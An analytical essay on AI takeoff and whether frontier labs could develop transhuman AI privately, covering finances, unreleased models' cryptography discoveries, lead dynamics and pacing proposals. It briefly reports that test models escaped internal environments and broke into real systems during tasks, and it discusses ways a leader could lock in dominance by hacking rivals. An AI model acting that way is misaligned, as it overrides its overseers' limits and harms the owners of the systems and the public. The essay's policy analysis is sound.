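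Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's study is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any large speed-up from the start, but the same bottleneck could still appear a little later.

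He also points out that the doubling would still matter even if AI didn't cause it. If progress doubled without research effort growing much faster, each unit of research must have achieved more than people expected. That would be a reason to raise estimates of r, at least if the gains aren't a one-time benefit of reasoning training.

A fast loop inside AI research might improve AI much more slowly at other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. A company's AI could become superhuman at tuning code that a program can check, but improve slowly at management or medicine because good training data is lacking. Tadepalli makes the same point about the forecasts for 2027, which assume that more of the same research will lead from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that is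 superhuman at everything. METR's study provides no evidence on that step. But a transhuman researcher might find a method that learns from much less data, which would turn the narrow gain into a broad one.

Even a strong feedback loop from AI doing AI research might not put one company far ahead of the others. In mid-2026 many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting Google DeepMind as a serious competitor because they expected the stronger internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic to keep those companies ahead. By November DeepMind's new Gemini models were competing with theirs again, although its own figures for automated research looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If better internal AI were already the main factor in the race, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. It may still be behind on unreleased models, which outsiders can't compare.

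## Can a developer build and use such a system without selling it widely?

A company whose AI did most of its research could, in principle, keep its best systems to itself and sell nothing. But it would first have to pay to build them. So far the money has come from customers who buy weaker systems and from investors who expect many more such customers. A developer might therefore need a mass market for weaker systems before it could build a transhuman one.

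### Who pays for the chips?

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Its revenue has grown quickly since then, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its spending has grown too, and the company is on track to pay out $45 billion more than it receives in 2026 and another $40 billion more in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

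OpenAI expects customers to pay for most of its future computing power. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing power in the long run, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). By July it had raised that figure to $856 billion and projected a total cash shortfall of $278 billion. If the two July figures cover the same years, customers would have to pay at least $578 billion.

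Anthropic has depended on its customers even more. According to its prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). It had therefore used only about $10 billion of investors' money, and customers had paid for most of the rest of its spending. In the first half of 2026, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out. On 19 November it completed the largest stock market launch on record, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

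If Anthropic kept all the proceeds, it would have about $212 billion. That is roughly a quarter of the $800 billion that Mowshowitz says it has committed to spend on computing power, so it can't meet those commitments without a great deal more income. But it could last for some time without any. Suppose OpenAI's revenue for 2026 comes to $35 billion, a guess based on the third quarter. With a shortfall of $45 billion, it would pay out about $80 billion in the year. A company with Anthropic's cash and OpenAI's spending could then go without sales for

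212 ÷ 80 = about 2.7 years

It would have less time if its spending kept rising, but two years might be enough if transhuman AI is as close as some forecasters think. Neither company could plausibly have raised this much money without first showing that people would pay for AI. A developer may therefore need a mass market to fund most of the work towards transhuman AI, but not the final stage.

Leaving the market early would gain a company surprisingly little. Epoch AI has estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development and about $2 billion on computing power for its users. If it had given the users' chips to its researchers, they would have had 1.4 times as much computing power. Assuming again that research labour and computing power are equally important,

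gain in the pace of algorithmic progress = √1.4 = 1.18

If OpenAI had stopped serving users and moved their computing power to research, it would have lost all its revenue, and its algorithms would have improved 18% faster. If users now take up half of a company's computing power, the gain would be 41%. Giving up the revenue makes sense only for a company that expects to reach transhuman AI before its money runs out.

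The money to build a transhuman system doesn't have to come from selling AI. Google can pay for its AI research out of advertising, and a government could use taxes. Adjusted for inflation, the whole atomic bomb project cost less than OpenAI spent in 2025. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm could learn on a single gaming graphics card, even a small team could afford the decisive training run, though it might need many years of funding to find the algorithm.

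### A company that sells nothing until the end

In "Fund UberTool?", a November 2008 post that became the first chapter of the book of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it plans to use each improved tool to make the next. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep the important advances to itself. When its costs are far below everyone else's, it will suddenly enter most of the world's industries and dominate them.

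Hanson asked his readers to imagine being venture capitalists. The possible reward was so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify an investment, but he asked what would convince them that the chance was even that high. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and most bursts of mutual improvement soon end. Hanson counted at most three in human history that were large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

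The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built computer tools in the 1960s, including the mouse, partly to improve its own work. Engelbart was right about how useful such tools would be. But other companies made most of the money from them years later, and the team never got far ahead of everyone else.

UberTool's plan to improve its own tools is now a common business plan. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors obviously find this plan believable, but Anthropic sells each generation of its tools, so they could see what the tools were worth before investing more. UberTool's investors would have had to take the company's word for what its tools were worth, perhaps for many years.

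Secrecy is also riskier when rivals have the same plan. In Hanson's story, only one company has found a promising set of tools, whereas several companies now use AI to improve AI. If one of them stopped selling for two years, its rivals might develop equally good systems and take all of its customers.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

One real company, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Sutskever said it would do nothing else until that first product was ready. Unlike UberTool, SSI did not propose to take over other industries. Its founders wanted to protect their research from the pressure to keep releasing products.

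Investors valued SSI at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had nothing to sell. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. In November 2025 Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that SSI had raised $3 billion. He argued that its disadvantage was smaller than it seemed, because larger companies spend much of their money on serving users, product features and sales staff.

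Epoch AI's figures support him only in part. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, but that research computing cost $5 billion, more than SSI had raised in its first year and a half. With so much less money, SSI could win only if a new idea mattered more than scale. Sutskever thinks AI has returned to an age when ideas matter most. SSI's plan to do without a mass market therefore depends on something close to the breakthrough claim.

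By then Sutskever was also less sure that SSI should wait until the end to release anything. He told Patel that superintelligence might take a long time to build, and that people would understand powerful AI much better if they could see it. As of that interview SSI had released nothing. It had shown that a famous researcher could raise billions of dollars without a product, but the leading companies were spending that much every few months.

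### What unreleased models have done

Several important results of 2026 came from models that the public couldn't use. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* confirms that the model wasn't available to the public. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for mathematics, and researchers were testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

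Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI did not say what the proof cost.

Other mathematicians could check the proof and build on it without having the model, as the single-system argument predicts. Thomas Bloom, who helped write a companion paper, asked whether the proof had taught people something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". But few people outside mathematics would notice any difference.

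HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found a much faster attack on it. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, months after announcing the model. The next day, the blog post *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) described the model as still unreleased.

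The work took about 60 hours and would have cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped the model keep track of its ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the central idea as unworkable, but another found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack worked.

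Breaking the smallest version of HAWK should have taken about 2^64 steps, and the new attack takes about 2^38. For a computer that does a billion steps a second,

old attack: 2^64 ÷ 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^10 seconds, or about 585 years

new attack: 2^38 ÷ 10^9 = 275 seconds, or less than five minutes

Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as large to be as secure as before, which removed much of its appeal. PostQuantum.com reported in September that its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. No one was using HAWK yet, so nobody had to replace it. But a single researcher with an unreleased model had ended the candidacy of a design that had survived two years of expert review.

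The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The model worked almost alone, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it produces the key. The AES attack would need about 4 × 10^31 chosen messages, so no one can run it, and the researchers had to check the mathematics instead. A company with a transhuman system could have the same problem on a larger scale, with results arriving faster than its staff could check them.

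Using a strong model was far cheaper than building one. OpenAI's 2025 spending would have paid for 340,000 projects at $100,000 each. If Anthropic had sold unrestricted access to Mythos Preview, anyone with $100,000 might have found the attack. Keeping the model private therefore let Anthropic choose who could use it, but did little to limit what it could do.

In October an internal research version of Claude solved a historical puzzle about the unexplained "seed" numbers behind some widely used elliptic-curve cryptography standards. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to give itself a secret way in. The usual story was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke sentence and then forgotten the sentence.

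Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning this story, and Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on a computer's clock in 1997 or 1998. A computer can try all of the about 63 million seconds in those two years, so the hard part was guessing that the generator had been started from the clock.

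Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had organised a reward for the answer, wrote a program that reproduced the seeds. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), he says the answer strengthens confidence in the standards, though he still can't explain why the method yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. The winners gave the reward to a charity, which tripled it to $36,864. Almost nothing else changed, and Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) tells readers they don't need to do anything.

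The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less useful as evidence about unreleased systems, because Understanding AI credits it to Claude, which could mean a model Anthropic sells or one it has not released. An earlier advance on the same problem did come from an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Anthropic reports that the research model raised the figure to 67.2%. The full proof is a far greater achievement, and its first effect was to settle the many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis.

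The most consequential case became public in December, in a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026). It said that both companies had been testing unreleased models when their researchers, working independently, discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so fixing a program won't remove them. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or say what the work had cost.

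On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI also say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they are treating the problem as urgent. They had expected to take several years to move their own systems to cryptography without these weaknesses, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

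In this case, models that nobody could buy changed the plans of two large companies and led the US government to tell others to hurry. They might have had a much larger effect if their owners had used the weaknesses to read other people's messages. But the statement is also evidence against the idea that only one owner would have such power, because two companies made discoveries of this kind within a few months of each other. Anthropic and OpenAI also point out that American companies aren't the only ones doing this research.

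A model can accidentally affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it, before anyone has decided to use it for real work. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal test environments. In some cases they broke into real computer systems while trying to complete a task.

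### How far do these cases reach?

These cases are good evidence for a modest version of the single-system claim, that an unreleased model can do work that matters to outsiders and only a few people need access to it. But nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and computer security, where a discovery needs little or no adoption to have an effect. None of the models designed a medicine that reached patients or reorganised an industry. They also weren't transhuman, so we can't tell from these cases how much further a transhuman system could get without customers.

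All these models also came from companies with large businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic had sold earlier models to millions of people, and that income helped pay for the private ones. These cases are therefore no evidence that a company like SSI could get as far without a product.

The public record is also selective. Companies announce their successes and rarely list the problems their models failed to solve, so the models may look more capable than they are. But a company that used a private model to trade shares, or a government that used one to spy, would have strong reason to keep it secret, so the record may also omit some uses. The most important use of unreleased models so far may be helping to develop their successors, which outsiders can barely see.

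### Between internal use and release

Companies have long used their models before selling them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026, and Mythos Preview was still unreleased on 29 July, so the company had been using the model for at least four weeks and probably much longer.

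A wait of the same length is worth more when progress is faster:

advantage = 2^(months of waiting ÷ months per doubling)

If time horizons grow at their average rate since 2019, a company that keeps its new models private for seven months would end up with a model whose time horizon is about twice that of the models it was selling at the start. If they double every 3.6 months, the latest reported rate, the private model's horizon would be nearly four times as long.

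Anthropic has now chosen to wait longer before releasing new models widely. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei said that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the programs that detect misuse. This pause is separate from the delay in training its next model, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, puts at six weeks or more. The company can still sell its older models, and that revenue can help pay for newer ones that most customers can't use.

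Anthropic's own staff also face limits on using the new models during the pause. Amodei said that the company had delayed full internal deployment of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9% in 14 days, so the wait sacrifices little progress.

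Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a long pause. The announcement was somewhat surprising, because a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did.

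In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. How long it can afford to do so depends partly on its rivals. If they keep releasing better models, Anthropic's customers can leave, and the company will lose income it needs for its next system. If the rivals also hold back their best models, all the companies can keep selling older ones, and the gap between the models they have and those the public can use will grow.

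## What would it mean for takeoff?

AI capability can rise smoothly or in a jump, and a developer can release its system widely or keep it internal. Takeoff would look very different to people outside the company in each of these four cases.

| How capability rises | Who has the system | What outsiders see beforehand | Time for institutions | Could one developer gain a lasting advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
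| Smoothly | Anyone who wants it | Every generation of models and its effects | Years, or months if the trend is steep | Unlikely, because rivals can study each step |
| Smoothly | Only the developer | Older models and whatever results the developer publishes | Little, unless someone outside has access | Possible, if progress is fast and the secret holds |
| In a jump | Anyone who wants it | Almost nothing | Days for cyberattacks, years for most economic effects | Unlikely, because the system spreads quickly |
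| In a jump | Only the developer | Nothing | Perhaps none | More likely than in any other case |

From 2019 to 2025, AI progress was mostly smooth, and companies usually released their best models within months of building them. If that continued up to transhuman level, takeoff would probably be slow, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubled within a single year. The danger would be complacency, since people may get used to each small improvement and never find one alarming enough to act on.

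A jump followed by wide release would surprise everyone at once, leaving no time to prepare. But the discoverer wouldn't stay ahead for long if the new method ran on cheap hardware, as Byrnes expects.

By late 2026, progress was still fairly smooth, but companies were keeping more of it to themselves. The models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography weren't for sale, and Anthropic had paused the general release of its new frontier models.

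### A steady climb that looks like a leap

A developer that improves its AI smoothly in private can surprise the public as much as one that has a breakthrough. Suppose the best public models have been doubling in ability every six months. Two companies start the year at the public level and release nothing until December.

The first company speeds up in January, and its AI then doubles every two months, reaching 64 by the end of the year. The second keeps to the old pace and reaches 4, until a new idea in December suddenly makes its AI 16 times better. It also ends the year at 64. When the two companies release their models, outsiders see the same thing, a system 16 times better than the old trend predicts:

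size of the jump = log₂(16) × 6 months = 24 months

Only people with inside access could have told the companies apart. Anyone who saw the first company's internal test scores would have known by spring that progress had sped up, while at the second company there was nothing to see until December. Inspectors could therefore give months of warning about steady progress made in secret, but very little about a true breakthrough.

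Whether a few months are enough depends on how fast institutions work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared them to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a law takes a year to pass and AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI will be able to finish tasks ten times as long by the time it passes.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

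The value of a lead depends on how quickly AI is improving:

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every six months, a company three months ahead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same three months allow six and a half doublings, and the leader's AI is about 90 times as capable.

The larger figure assumes that the fast doublings last for the whole three months. If progress instead speeds up from doubling every six months to doubling every two weeks, then hits a bottleneck after three fast doublings, the leader is never quite ten times ahead. A rival on the same path reaches the same bottleneck three months after the leader.

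To make a temporary advantage last, the leader would have to use it for something its rivals couldn't undo, such as breaking into their computers, buying up the supply of chips or persuading a government to shut the rivals down. If that worked, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead nobody else could contest. But even a 90-fold lead in AI might not be enough, because a government with nuclear submarines could still threaten to retaliate unless the leader could find the submarines or stop their missiles. Doing either would probably take new hardware as well as software.

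A rival could also steal the leader's model. If capability doubles every two weeks and a spy copies the model every four weeks, the leader's model is never more than four times as capable as the rival's, provided the rival has the chips to run the copy. Rivals also benefit from published ideas and their own research. Google DeepMind's research helped it catch up with the leading public models in 2026.

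### How far apart are developers now?

The gaps between released models are fairly short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. By this measure, any company with a released model better than Kimi is less than 93 days behind the leader. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 93 days.

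China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the smallest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a percentage is hard to convert into time, since 3% could be a few weeks of progress on one test and a year on another.

These figures also leave out unreleased models. If the leader keeps its best model private for six months while its rivals release theirs immediately, its real lead is six months longer than its public lead.

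The gap could also change if American companies slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore divide Chinese ability into two parts. One comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. They consider distillation especially important because its effect may be large and companies could do more to prevent it.

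If much of China's progress depends on American models, slower progress at the American frontier would slow China too. Distillation requires access to the better model, so a developer that doesn't release its best system makes it much harder for rivals to catch up by distilling it.

### Could one project outgrow everyone else?

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey of technological jumps, doubts that one project would overtake the rest of the world. She argues that the project would need either one enormous jump or slightly faster growth for a very long time. Luck is extremely unlikely to keep one project growing faster for that long, so it would need a lasting advantage that nobody else had, and finding one would itself be an enormous jump.

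Grace argues that no human invention has ever put one group so far ahead. Humans did overtake other animals, but species share almost no useful information with each other, whereas groups of people share a great deal.

She also thinks a secretive project would grow more slowly. An inventor of writing who kept it private would have recorded far less knowledge than a society with many writers. Technologies also improve as people use them, and a project that hides its work benefits less from this.

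Being able to copy an AI weakens the comparison with writing. A company that runs 100,000 copies of an AI researcher has a society of readers and writers inside its own data centres and can still read everything outsiders publish. Grace's point about use is stronger, because copies of one system may all overlook the same faults.

The speed of growth also matters. A company that produces a thousandth as much as the rest of the world needs ten doublings to match it, if nobody else grows. That takes five years at one doubling every six months, but only 20 weeks at one every two weeks. Grace accepts that an AI matching the world's productivity within days could probably stop its rivals, but she had heard no good evidence that such rapid growth was likely. Factories and supply chains wouldn't improve that quickly, even though software might.

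### Release or restriction?

Wide release shows people what AI can do and gives them time to adapt. Security teams can use the system to find flaws in their own software, and schools and employers can start to change how they work. But criminals can use it too. Restricting access makes misuse harder, but it also gives the public less warning and gives the few people with access more power over everyone else.

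Rules that apply only to released models could make secrecy more attractive. If a company has to pass months of tests before it sells a model, but none before it uses the model for its own research, the easiest way to comply is to use the model only internally.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

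Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance nationally and abroad. But the law doesn't require companies to get permission before using a model internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI spent every 15 minutes in 2025.

The US federal government has focused on the release of models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

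Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. Outsiders can't easily judge how the system works because, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. But a check 30 days before release doesn't apply to a model that its developer never plans to release.

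### Amodei's proposals

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of the leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. It warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By December it had 1,386 signatures.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on reducing the risks can keep up. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law, several of which would apply to models nobody can buy. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.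 The government could block internal training and use as well as sales.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports all of these measures, though he expects disputes over what to block because the science of assessing AI risks is still poor. The evaluators, some of whom Anthropic has already begun working with, could be especially useful against steady progress in secret. But they may not be free to tell the public much of what they learn, as METR found when Anthropic removed much of its evidence.

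Amodei also wants to limit how quickly companies can use AI to build its successors. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

The company would keep doing research during the wait, but with its previous model. A simple estimate of the time it loses is

days lost = days of waiting × (1 − pace with old model ÷ pace with new model)

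Suppose the old model makes research three times as fast as people alone would, and the new one makes it four times as fast. A 60-day wait then sets the company back 15 days. If the new model makes research 30 times as fast, the wait sets it back 54 days. So the same wait delays a company much more after a jump than after a small improvement.

Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait after every new frontier model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). Lifland expects the 60-day wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates come from versions of the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

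Lifland's estimate also generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. If the rule covered only much stronger models, a company might avoid the wait by improving its AI in many small steps.

Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two, but this 14-day wait alone almost certainly wouldn't gain that much. Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop the car, and he took Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50. After learning of the wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

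Lifland also wants a pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

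However, if only American companies waited, a 126-day delay would be longer than the 93-day gap between the best proprietary model and Kimi. The United States might still keep some of its lead, because China would have less to learn from American models during the delay, and American companies may have better unreleased models.

### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. Companies could pass each threshold only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. In principle, the limits would cover unreleased systems as fully as public ones.

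Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues for shared rules because a cautious company can fall behind, and says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost". That month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

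OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI does suggest a measure, which Pachocki had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. It is called perplexity, and it shows how well a model predicts text:

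perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gives to the correct next token

The typical probability is a geometric mean. If it is one in four, perplexity is 4, and if it is one in two, perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

A limit on perplexity could miss some of the most important improvements, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company might stay within the limit while its AI surpassed every human scientist. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) raises a similar objection. It adds that the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

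### Who should set the pace?

Some critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), the term for an industry shaping regulation to benefit itself instead of the public. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast the race goes.

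This criticism fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. A company with Anthropic's money can pay for constant testing much more easily than a start-up, and if every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. But a wait that applied only to the strongest models would hold the leader back most and let its rivals catch up. Amodei also opposes some protections that companies often want. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws, and that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits.

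If companies set their own limits instead, competition could make the limits meaningless. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company commit to a maximum safe speed of development, with an exception if keeping the promise would let a demonstrably less cautious competitor get ahead. When leads last only three months, a company could often find a reason to use it.

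In late 2026, a new federal law seemed unlikely to pass soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic, and Republicans in Congress had done little to regulate AI development. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could change after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though the White House might still resist.

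### Preparing for systems nobody can see

Kapoor and colleagues favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from AI, whoever controls it. They consider it the most neglected defence. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025 that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, because everyone then depends on a handful of companies to keep it safe. They prefer to strengthen defences where an attack would do damage, for example by fixing vulnerable software or screening orders for dangerous DNA.

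Resilience works even if nobody has found the hidden system. Stronger cryptography, for example, protects messages equally well from a criminal with a public model and a government with a secret one. It would also help after a sudden breakthrough, which inspectors might have seen no sign of beforehand.

But defenders need to know what to strengthen and have time to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI could start replacing their weak cryptography because their own models had found the flaws, but the work will still take months. If someone else had found the flaws first and kept quiet, the two companies wouldn't have known what to fix. Resilience also offers less protection against an owner who uses a private system to win elections or dominate markets without breaking into anything.
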